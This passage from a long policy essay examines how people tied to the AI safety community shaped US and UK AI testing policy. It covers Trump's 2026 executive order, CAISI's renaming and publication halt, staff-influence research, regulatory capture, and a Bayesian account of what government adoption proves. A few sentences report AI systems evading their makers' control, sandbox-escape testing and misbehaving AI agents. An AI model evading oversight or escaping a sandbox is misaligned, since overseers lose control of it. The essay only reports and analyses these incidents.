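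Rumman Chowdhury, the former UK Taskforce adviser, called the reversal "a 180" and feared that the administration wanted to own evaluations as a political tool. A government may want to test powerful models because it fears them, wants to use them, or wants leverage over the companies. The treatment of Anthropic that summer made her concern somewhat more plausible.

### The executive order of June 2026

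Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days. Hassett's comparison with medicines turned out to be too strong, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market, while the order did not require models to pass a test before release.

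The order gave the main role to agencies other than CAISI. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. The order also directed agencies to strengthen the defences of military and civilian networks, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

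Some officials thought this gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Bessent had both favoured the order, though Axios reported that they had also clashed.

Within days the administration went beyond voluntary testing. On 12 June it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take its models offline. Sy and Hudgins, reporting for PBS, called this unprecedented. The White House said Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Later that month it asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to users the government had approved. Semafor described the new reviews as only "nominally voluntary". Biden's order did not restrict a model's release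 in this way.

### The halt to public assessments

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could still test models internally and work with other agencies. On 26 June Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that public findings help the researchers and companies that study AI.

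The halt had at least one exception. On 17 July, NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. The assessment found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out in June, and that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The exception suggests that officials were less concerned about publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models than those of American ones, though one assessment isn't enough evidence of a policy.

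By November the Associated Press had reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. If "research" included guidance, that was too broad, because in early December NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft advice about measuring "uplift", how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. It had also issued advice on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. Outsiders could still learn how CAISI thought companies should test their models, but not what its own tests of the leading American models had found.

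The White House was similarly secretive about its new review process. Semafor reported that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a meeting where the White House planned to brief companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials have good reason to withhold instructions for breaking into a bank, but this does not explain why they could not publish the rules for choosing and reviewing models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept the outputs of high-stakes AI on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence.

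### The White House takes closer control

In response to reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump in September asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". Six developers joined the White House in an Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). He then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that the force had no statutory authority. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards.

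CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

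Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would let politicians alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Support for a larger budget also came from outside the network. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered the centre underfunded, and OpenAI urged policymakers to strengthen it.

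Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted the government to go further. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) describes a letter in which they called for federal safety standards and independent testing. They wanted agencies to check whether models could escape a "sandbox", an isolated environment that developers use for tests. Rounds's support is hard to count as independent, because his office had hosted fellows funded by Open Philanthropy and AI companies.

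### How independent the change was

The decision to support testing was more independent of the network than any other US government decision involving it. Bessent, Wiles, Hassett and Cairncross have no documented pay, training or past employment tying them to the network. They also had political reasons to avoid the policy, since it made the administration appear to be copying Biden. Britain's Labour government also kept an institute it had inherited, but Labour had never campaigned against the people who built it.

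The order's design strengthens this conclusion. If CAISI's staff had persuaded the White House to test models, they would be very unlikely to have recommended giving the central role to the Treasury and the NSA. Officials apparently wanted testing enough to start a new process outside CAISI, which the network had helped to build, and then limited what CAISI could publish.

They were less independent in how they carried out the decision. CAISI had inherited its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, its experience testing unreleased models and at least one prominent adviser, Christiano. Nobody has published a list showing how many of the original staff were still there in 2026. Semafor reported that the new framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, so the process that the NSA and the Treasury now run may include methods that people from the network helped develop.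 Without the institute, the administration could still have turned to the NSA for cyber tests, but arranging access to unreleased models would probably have taken longer.

The draft guidance on uplift is an example of this continuity. Three years after the House Science Committee's leaders criticised RAND's study of AI and biological weapons, the Trump administration, which had no sympathy for RAND's donors, was preparing advice on how to measure uplift. NIST might have taken up the subject anyway, since companies also use these measurements, but the network had worked on it early.

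The evidence that alarmed the White House also came partly from a company with links to the network. Anthropic built Mythos, warned about its abilities and chose who could use it first. But the NSA and the organisations with early access could see for themselves what Mythos did. Any attempt by Anthropic to exaggerate the danger, whether to attract attention or to win rules that suited it, would also have backfired, because the government's export controls soon took its models offline.

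The government depends more heavily on companies for the rest of its information. Its testing agreements are voluntary, and it can't easily see how developers train their models. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit that studies machine learning security, told Goldman that his group had identified 23 security risks inside the "black box" of advanced models that only the companies can address. He worried about trusting the companies to police themselves.

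Officials also agreed to something narrower than what many in the network believe. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Someone can want to test whether a model can attack a bank without thinking that AI might destroy humanity. The reports of September 2026 were closer to the network's main fear, the loss of human control, but Trump responded mostly by asking the companies to police themselves.

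## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether placed staff change policy

The table compares the six cases. The disclosure column covers what an outsider could have learned at the time without leaks or a formal request for records.

| Case | Kind of tie | Who selected | Who paid | Authority | Disclosed at the time | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Belief, past work, research grants and friendship, for five of the 14 people named | Ministers chose Hogarth; the Taskforce and its department chose the rest | The state, for its own staff; secondees' terms are unknown | Testing and advice, with no power over companies | Names and careers, but little on conflicts below the chair | Labour kept the institute and its work on loss of control |
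| Horizon fellows in Congress | Pay and training | Horizon chose fellows; offices accepted them | Horizon, at first with money from Open Philanthropy's donors | Junior, under senior staff | Many names and placements, but not each donor's share | Neither the licensing plan nor the GAIN AI Act was law by mid-June 2026 |
| Matheny, Buchanan and RAND | Past employment; grants to RAND | Matheny chose Buchanan | The government, through Georgetown, for Buchanan | Senior White House advisers; RAND advised from outside | Careers, but not Buchanan's pay terms or RAND's drafts | Most chip controls survived; Trump revoked the AI order |
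| Christiano at the US institute | Past work, personal relationship, belief | Reportedly the commerce secretary | The government, as far as is known | Ran tests of advanced models | The appointment, a month after reporters revealed it | Testing continued under a new name |
| Staff paid by Schmidt and AI companies | Pay; past employment | Nonprofits and host offices | Schmidt, companies and other donors, through nonprofits | Mostly fellows and advisers | Company names for the Senate fellows; little about Schmidt | Nobody has traced a specific policy to them |
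| Burns at CAISI | Past employment at Anthropic and OpenAI | The Commerce Department | The government | Agency head, for a few days | His career, but not a clear reason for his removal | The government expanded testing without him |

### Scarce experts, short deadlines and late disclosure

In most of these cases, officials wanted AI specialists quickly and could find few outside the AI companies and outside the groups that Open Philanthropy funded. The UK summit, the deadlines in Biden's order and the Senate's wait for new fellows added to the hurry.

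Much of the testimony that qualified people were scarce comes from those who did the hiring or belonged to the field, and they had reason to stress it. But Trump's Commerce Department had no obligation to the network and also picked a former alignment researcher, which is hard to explain unless the field really was small.

Financial details usually came out late. Buchanan's pay terms, for example, stayed private until 2026, though earlier disclosure would have helped both him and his critics.

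The cases differ most clearly in whom donors paid, and they mostly paid people with little authority. Horizon's fellows worked under senior congressional staff, while Hogarth, Buchanan and Christiano held public posts with no known donor salary. Marc Aidinoff's outside funding ended when he became acting chief of staff at the White House science office.

Stronger ties weren't associated with more lasting policies either. The chip controls, which mostly survived, came from people whose tie was a former job, while the licensing plan failed despite a donor-funded fellow in a sponsor's office. Six cases can't establish a rule, especially since they became known because they were controversial, but they don't suggest that paying for a fellow is enough to produce a law.

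### Whether staff change what legislators do

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether congressional staff have influence of their own or carry out their employers' wishes. The two are hard to tell apart because politicians often hire people who already agree with them, as Senator Rounds may have done.

In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) studied staff who changed offices. They linked two House members if the same senior or policy aide had worked for both within roughly the previous six years, then tested whether linked members were more alike than their party, district, seniority and other traits would predict. Their data covered the seven Congresses from 1997 to 2010.

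The effects were small. When a linked colleague's score for legislative effectiveness was one point higher, a member's own score was about 0.04 points higher, on a scale where the average was about 1. This held for links through senior aides, such as chiefs of staff, but the result was inconclusive when policy aides were included. For voting records, links through senior aides alone made no detectable difference, while links through senior and policy aides together had a coefficient of 0.028. Party and district explained nearly everything else about how members voted.

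Montgomery and Nyhan also ran tests that should have found nothing if staff were the cause. Members linked through junior aides, who have little say over bills, showed no reliable resemblance. Neither did members who would share a senior aide only in a later Congress, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one. They concluded that like-minded hiring explained at least part of the similarity in voting. A similar test in three state legislatures found no consistent effect on voting.

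Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, found much larger effects on the amount of legislation. They used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, covering about 15,000 personal staff, of whom roughly 2,800 changed offices. If an office starts writing more bills when an aide arrives, and the aide's old office starts writing fewer, the aide probably caused some of the change. By this method, staff accounted for at least 40 per cent of the gap in bills between the more and less productive halves of the House, but only 20 to 25 per cent for bills that got out of committee or passed the House. The effect began when an aide arrived and lasted until the aide left, so a fellow who stays a year or two might affect an office's output for only that long.

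Writing more bills is different from changing what they aim to do. Kao and Ji found that members accounted for most of the left–right differences between offices' bills, while staff accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences on a second scale, which captures less partisan disagreements. Worry about advanced AI crossed party lines in 2023, so aides may have unusual freedom on AI. That is an extrapolation, because the scale comes from a statistical analysis of votes and does not measure opinions on AI.

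Kao and Ji also point out that their method credits staff with any help they keep receiving as they change jobs, including ideas or draft bills from lobbyists. An aide who could call on experts at RAND or CSET would look more productive, even if those experts had done the work. Critics of the network worry about this kind of help, and the study can't separate its effect from the aide's own ability.

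Neither study isolates people like Horizon's fellows. Montgomery and Nyhan counted anyone with "fellow" in their title as policy staff but did not report results for fellows alone. Kao and Ji's payroll records presumably omit people paid by outsiders. Both studies also leave out Senate offices and committee staff, where Politico found most of the fellows it identified.

The closest study of fellows is *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024). It compared science and engineering fellows, who spend a year in Congress, with the legislative staff around them. The fellows found it easier to obtain and use scientific information, but they used it mostly to support positions the office had already taken, in almost the same proportions as other staff. The researchers had expected fellows to use it more often to help an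 office form a new position.

This supports the senators' offices that told Politico their fellows did not set policy. But the research concerned energy, environment and science, subjects on which many offices had settled views. An office with no position on advanced AI in 2023 would have given a fellow more room to influence its views. Two of the researchers had worked for AAAS, which places fellows in Congress, although a finding that fellows rarely change an office's mind does little to promote the programme.

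Based on the research as a whole, specialist fellows probably increase how much work an office does on AI. There is much less evidence that they reverse a politician's views.

### Regulatory capture and AI companies

Critics often describe the network's influence as "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as capture only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence.

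In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, showing them a list of ways companies might influence government. The experts identified agenda-setting as important in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and the capture of academics in 10. In seven, they mentioned the social or intellectual status of industry figures. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and they mainly feared weak regulation or none. Companies using regulation to affect competition, the danger that critics of licensing had stressed, came up in only three interviews.

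One interviewee said some government roles had no funding or needed outside money. Another, a former congressional staffer, thought that technical experts in congressional offices made "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. Critics had feared that Horizon's fellows would have the opposite effect. The same staffer said companies can support people who already share their views instead of paying others to change their minds, much as Open Philanthropy appears to have done.

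The interviews record what informed people believed about influence but don't measure it. The sample was small and not random, and the list of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The researchers asked only about companies and interviewed grantmakers from a technology foundation as experts, so the study can't show whether philanthropies use the same methods. The study also came from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded. That does not discredit the answers, but it makes it odd that a study of outside influence on AI policy left out donors.

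### Capture through a shared outlook

The law professor James Kwak has described a form of capture that needs no bribe or promise of a job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators had so often sided with banks in the two decades before the crash of 2007–2009. Many of them sincerely believed that freer markets would benefit the public. Kwak argued that they had partly absorbed this belief from bankers, through three mechanisms:

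- **Identity:** people trust those they see as members of their own group. In experiments, participants gave more money to members of their group even when the groups were arbitrary.
- **Status:** people defer to those with prestige, including on matters unrelated to its source. Participants in one experiment offered more money to "stars" of a trivia quiz, although the researchers had assigned the title almost at random.
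- **Relationships:** people find it harder to act against someone they meet regularly and whose good opinion they want.

Kwak expected these pressures to matter most when an issue is technically complex, because officials who can't judge an argument themselves rely on their trust in the person making it.

Parts of this account fit the AI safety network well. Few ministers or senators could check a claim about whether a model might escape human control. Some of the people making such claims, including Yoshua Bengio, had great prestige, and personal contacts helped the UK Taskforce recruit. The account fits Christiano and Leung less well. They came from the field and did not acquire its outlook by regulating it, so their appointments are better described as selection. If cultural capture took place, it more likely affected the politicians and career officials who then worked with them.

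The larger difficulty is that Kwak was explaining why officials favour an industry, while many in the network want to restrict one. He did consider a similar case, the Environmental Protection Agency. People who join it often care strongly about the environment already, and some critics say environmental groups have captured it. The comparison suits the testing institutes, which also attract people who believe in their mission. But Congress has passed laws that specify what the agency must protect. The AI institutes had no such law, so their early staff had more freedom to decide which dangers counted.

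R Street, a free-market think tank, uses another theory, "Bootleggers and Baptists". In the story behind the name, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it brings them customers. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Under this theory, the network can be sincere and still useful to companies that want protection from competitors. Sam Altman's support for licensing fits the theory, but Anthropic's public opposition does not.

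The network's links to AI companies could also produce ordinary regulatory capture, in which officials become too lenient with the industry. Kwak thought bank regulators sympathised with bankers partly because they were often the same people at different points in their careers. None of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 thought regulators identified with the AI industry like this. Since then, Elizabeth Kelly, Tarun Chhabra and Rishi Sunak have taken roles at Anthropic, and Christiano has joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Officials who come from these companies, or hope to work for them, might fear advanced AI and still be reluctant to confront the people building it. No evidence has emerged that any of the four was lenient with a company while in office, but this risk deserves as much attention as the influence of donors.

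Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part was separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official who fears AI after talking to AI researchers may have yielded to their status or been persuaded by a good argument.

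Calling the result "capture" also assumes the policy harmed the public, which the two sides dispute. The interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 goals for AI regulation. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will disagree about whether testing AI serves the public, regardless of how officials came to support testing.

Agencies could adopt Kwak's remedies without settling that dispute. He suggested recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds, seeking outside scientific review and appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. Devil's advocates would suit the British institute, whose hiring scheme doesn't check for a range of views. Outside criticism may not be enough by itself. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial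 liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him, and the Fed did not change its policy.

### What press investigations leave out

Reporters have done well at establishing who was present and who had access. They found out who attended a closed Senate forum, who paid Buchanan and whom Christiano had lived with. To show that these people had an effect, reporters would also need to know what each office would have done with someone else in the job. Kao and Ji could estimate this for House staff because they had thousands of moves to compare. Horizon has far fewer fellows, and their jobs differ more.

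The investigations also started with people who had ties to the network, then looked for policies connected to them. Reporters have little reason to write about a fellow who spent a year answering letters, or about a senator who proposed strict AI rules without the network's help. Hawley may be one such senator, since he backed the licensing plan and had no reported Horizon fellow. One case proves little, but a reporter who looks only at offices with fellows can't compare them with offices that had none.

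Academic work based on press coverage has the same problem. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 news articles and identified 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture. Their count helps to show what forms influence can take, but not how common it is, because journalists had already chosen which events to cover.

A better study would take every AI bill from one Congress, record which sponsors had outside-funded fellows, and compare those bills with the rest. Offices that take a fellow probably already care more about AI, so the fairest comparison would be with offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one. Horizon presumably knows which offices those were and could publish the list or share it with researchers.

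## How much a government's adoption supports a field whose own people helped to adopt it

Placed staff matter to anyone who treats a policy as evidence, even if nobody can show that the staff changed it. Supporters of AI safety research reason that governments examined its claims and acted on them, so informed outsiders must have found the claims sound. That follows only if the officials would probably have acted differently had the claims been wrong.

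### What one adoption is worth

Let S stand for the statement that the field's central claims are sound: advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and research and testing can make one less likely. Let A stand for a government's adoption of those claims, for example by founding an institute to test AI models. The strength of A as evidence for S is the likelihood ratio:

P(A | S) / P(A | not S)

The numerator is the probability that the government would adopt the claims if they were sound, and the denominator is the probability that it would adopt them if they were unsound. Multiplying the earlier odds on S by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and the adoption provides no evidence about whether the claims are sound.

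Nobody has measured these probabilities for any real government, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the field's claims are sound. An official with no earlier commitment to the field adopts the claims with probability 0.6 if they are sound and 0.2 if they are not. The ratio is 3, so adoption by this official should raise the reader's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. A network member who was convinced before taking office adopts them with probability 0.9 if they are sound and 0.8 if they are not. That ratio is 1.125, so the reader's confidence should rise only to about 53 per cent.

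In this example the network member is more likely than the detached assessor to approve sound claims, but the member's approval carries little weight because it would probably have come even if the claims were unsound. A refusal carries more weight. The member refuses with probability 0.1 if the claims are sound and 0.2 if they are not, so a refusal halves the odds that they are sound. A refusal by the detached assessor (0.4 against 0.8) also halves them. So if someone from the network tested advanced models in government and reported that the danger was exaggerated, outsiders should take that as seriously as the same report from someone with no ties to the field.

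Outsiders often can't tell whether someone from the network made the decision. If there is a 70 per cent chance that someone from the network did, the probability of adoption is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 when the claims are sound, and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 when they are not. The table gives the result for other levels of uncertainty.

| Chance that the network decided | Adoption if sound | Adoption if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in S, from 50% |
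|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 53% |

Adoption quickly becomes weaker evidence for the field's claims as a reader grows more suspicious that network members made the decision. Network members adopt these claims more often than detached assessors do, so adoption is itself evidence that they were in charge. A reader who thought this 70 per cent likely before the government adopted the claims should think it about 83 per cent likely afterwards. Disclosure is therefore useful for more than exposing misconduct, because learning that a detached official made the decision would raise the reader's confidence in the claims from 57 per cent to 75.

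The ratio is the same whatever probability the reader starts with. A sceptic who gave S a 20 per cent chance would raise that to 43 per cent after a detached assessor's adoption, but only to 22 per cent after a network member's. Sceptics and believers can therefore agree on how strongly an adoption supports S even if they disagree about how likely S is.

How much a government's adoption supports the field's claims depends on why the government acted. A minister might want AI models tested to attract investment or keep up with an ally. Such motives make adoption more likely even if the field's claims are unsound, so the adoption is weaker evidence for those claims. The officials who supported chip controls because of Chinese hypersonic missiles would have supported them whatever the truth about advanced AI. An adoption also supports only the claims that officials accepted, which may be narrower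 than the field's.

### When a second government adds weight

Four decisions look like good evidence for the field: the founding of the British and American institutes in 2023, Labour's retention of the British one, and the Trump administration's return to testing in 2026. Someone who gave each decision a likelihood ratio of 3 could multiply the ratios only if each government judged the matter separately. In that case, even odds would rise to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

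In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice, someone unable to judge a subject directly, should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the larger group. Governments were mostly novices about advanced AI in 2023, so a member of the public who relies on a government's verdict is a novice trusting another novice's choice of experts.

Let X be the first government's adoption and Y the second's. Applied to them, Goldman's calculation is:

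P(X and Y | S) / P(X and Y | not S) = [P(X | S) / P(X | not S)] × [P(Y | X and S) / P(Y | X and not S)]

The first bracket is the value of the first adoption. The second is what the other government adds, which is how much more likely it is to agree with the first government when the claims are sound than when they are not.

Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe everything the guru believes. They agree with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second bracket equals 1 and even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, if the rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

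A second government that copies the first therefore leaves the reader at 75 per cent. If it judges independently, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the combined ratio is 9 and the reader should reach 90 per cent. A government might also fall between these extremes. For example, it might listen to the first one's reasons, look for mistakes, and then agree with probability 0.8 if the claims are sound and 0.5 if they are not. That would take the reader to about 83 per cent.

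Goldman described two ways a second opinion can be at least partly independent. The second person can reach it by a separate route, as another eyewitness does, or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. The NSA could do this in 2026 by using Mythos itself. Alternatively, the second person can hear the first expert's reasons, consider objections the expert missed, and accept the conclusion only if those objections fail. The leaders of the House Science Committee came closest to this, because they criticised the field as self-referential in 2023 and their committee approved a bill for a testing centre the next year.

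Two governments that rely on the same adviser may not reach their judgments independently, even if neither copies the other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices can assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. Paul Christiano advised the British Taskforce in 2023 and ran the American institute's tests from 2024. If the two bodies agreed in those years about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, this may be partly because Christiano influenced both.

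Goldman also warned that a bias can affect a whole field, which a novice will find much harder to detect than one expert's financial interest. Researchers who compete for money may get into the habit of overstating their evidence, especially to outsiders. He cited a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time and those sponsored by drug companies only 5 per cent. Companies may have paid mainly for trials of promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that money changed anyone's findings. But a reader can still expect good news from a company's study, and so learns less from it. The main funder of AI safety was a nonprofit, but it had a strong opinion about the answer.

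### Coady, Lackey and Barnett on followers

Goldman's critics argue that followers' agreement can be stronger evidence than he allowed. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) rejected the principle that dependent opinions add nothing and said that Goldman's proof relied on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explains Coady's reasoning with an example about weather forecasts. People who repeat one forecaster's predictions may know nothing about the weather but a good deal about forecasters. If they chose that forecaster because of a good record, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable, which makes the forecast more credible.

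The same could be true of ministers. Rishi Sunak and Gina Raimondo didn't need to understand how a language model works to be good judges of whom to ask. Senior politicians choose between competing advisers all the time, and some are good at it.

Coady still thought Goldman's principle pointed to something true, which he illustrated with what economists call information cascades. People choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices. Once several have made the same choice, it can be sensible for the next person to ignore their own information and copy them. Everyone after that may be acting rationally, but their choices provide no new information. If other governments founded testing institutes mainly because Britain and the United States had done so, a long list of institutes would be the result of such a cascade.

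Jennifer Lackey, another critic of the principle, distinguished two ways of relying on a source. Someone who relies on it autonomously checks whether it is reliable, watches for contrary evidence and compares its claim with what they already know, while someone who relies on it non-autonomously just repeats the claim. Lackey argued that a person who relies on a source autonomously adds support even if the source is the only basis for their belief. In her view, someone who would believe anything the source said is irrational and doesn't count as an expert's equal.

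In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett (2019) accepted much of this but thought a simpler test explained it, namely whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement in advance. Suppose a student copies an answer from a reliable classmate after double-checking it. The student's agreement adds support if they sometimes find and correct a mistake, because it wasn't certain beforehand, but it adds nothing if they never change an answer.

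People can also fail this test without having met. Barnett imagined millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody can misapply. Their unanimous verdict deserves 90 per cent confidence, the same as one person's. Two institutes that ran the same evaluation on the same AI model would be in a similar position. Matching results would suggest that both had run the evaluation properly, but not that it measured anything dangerous.

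Barnett's account also limits how far a politician's trust in an adviser counts as evidence that the adviser is reliable. If the student is known to have vetted the classmate, the vetting counts in the classmate's favour, but copying the answer afterwards adds nothing. Similarly, if Raimondo examined Christiano's record before choosing him, her choice is some evidence that he was reliable, but accepting his advice later would add little. Nobody has published a record of what checks she made.

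Agreement from a critic is stronger evidence than agreement from a supporter because it is harder to predict. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) found weaknesses in how effective altruists and longtermists think about AI's social and political effects. The organisation, which focuses on present harms, nevertheless said it took long-term risks seriously. This modestly supports the field, though AlgorithmWatch also thought that superintelligence received far too much attention.

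### How closely AI safety researchers depend on one another

The value of the field's internal agreement depends on how its members form their opinions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and argue that its recruitment and research reinforce each other.

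Ahmed began the work in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton University. They started with the grants of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and examined four kinds of activity:

- web forums and career advice, through which newcomers learn the field's ideas and find jobs;
- forecasts of how AI will develop;
- AI safety research;
- prize competitions.

Shared reading, unreviewed research and the AI safety community's own institutions could each spread one mistake to many people. In the podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, from Overthink, Ahmed said that many members of the community had read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Researchers posted work on forums without peer review, and others built on it very quickly. The community also had its own donors, nonprofits, think tanks and polling organisations. A politician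 who consulted a think tank, a survey and a researcher might therefore have heard from the same community each time.

The study is good evidence that the conditions for dependence exist, but it doesn't measure dependence. That would require finding out how often members reject one another's claims, or what they do when a forecast fails. People who read the same books can still disagree strongly about them. The study also started from a funder's grants, which tends to turn up people who share a funder. Ahmed isn't neutral either, since she told Overthink that established institutions had quickly fallen "for this hype".

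The study's own review process had a similar weakness. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. One of the editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that several of the papers had been hard to publish because reviewers in computing objected to criticism of their community. He may be right, but AI safety researchers could give the same excuse for publishing on their own forums.

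Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out, so they couldn't say whether AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared it with AI ethics. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Among safety researchers, 73.5 per cent of collaborations were with other safety specialists, and among ethics researchers, 68.2 per cent were with other ethics specialists.

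So the network's critics in AI ethics are nearly as insular as the network, and their agreement with one another counts for less for the same reason. But the two fields overlap. Roytburg and Miller sorted people by the keywords in their papers, and about half of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. They also left out preprints and looked only at conferences, where outsiders are more likely to review the work, so they may have missed the most closed part of AI safety, the work that people publish only on forums.

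Sympathetic observers of the field have noticed the problem too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observed that researchers worried about existential risk had built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and had perhaps lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

### Origins, expertise and ministers' consent

Defenders of the field can rightly object that where a belief came from doesn't make it false. Even the network member's ratio is slightly above 1, so adoption doesn't count against the field's claims. Someone who was already 90 per cent confident in those claims because of the field's experiments and arguments would end up at 91 per cent. The network's role would count against the claims only if its members were more likely to win over governments when their claims were unsound, and none of the cases suggests that. The objection is a reason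 not to discount the field's other evidence, but it doesn't make a government's adoption stronger evidence.

Another objection is that in a small field the competent people will inevitably know one another. Governments that want advice on volcanoes hire volcanologists, who have usually trained together and cited one another for years, and nobody takes those ties as evidence that volcanoes are harmless. Accounting for insiders' competence can raise the ratio a lot, because the ratio depends on the ability to tell good claims from bad, and detachment is only one source of that ability. An insider who would adopt sound claims with probability 0.9 and unsound ones with probability 0.3 gives a ratio of 3, the same as the detached assessor, while a detached official who knows nothing about the subject and decides at random gives a ratio of 1.

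How much AI safety insiders benefit from this depends on the claim. People who test whether a model can break into a computer network find out quickly if they were wrong, as volcanologists do from eruptions, so the testers' expertise should make them much less likely to accept a false claim. Researchers who predicted that AI would escape human control had little such feedback until recently, though by 2026 incidents of AI agents misbehaving had begun to provide some. Many people also joined the field because they already believed in the danger, like the imaginary student whose career Ahmed and colleagues describe at the start of their paper. Expertise that people acquire in order to act on a belief is a weaker check on that belief. For forecasts about loss of control, the ratio probably stays much closer to 1 than to 3.

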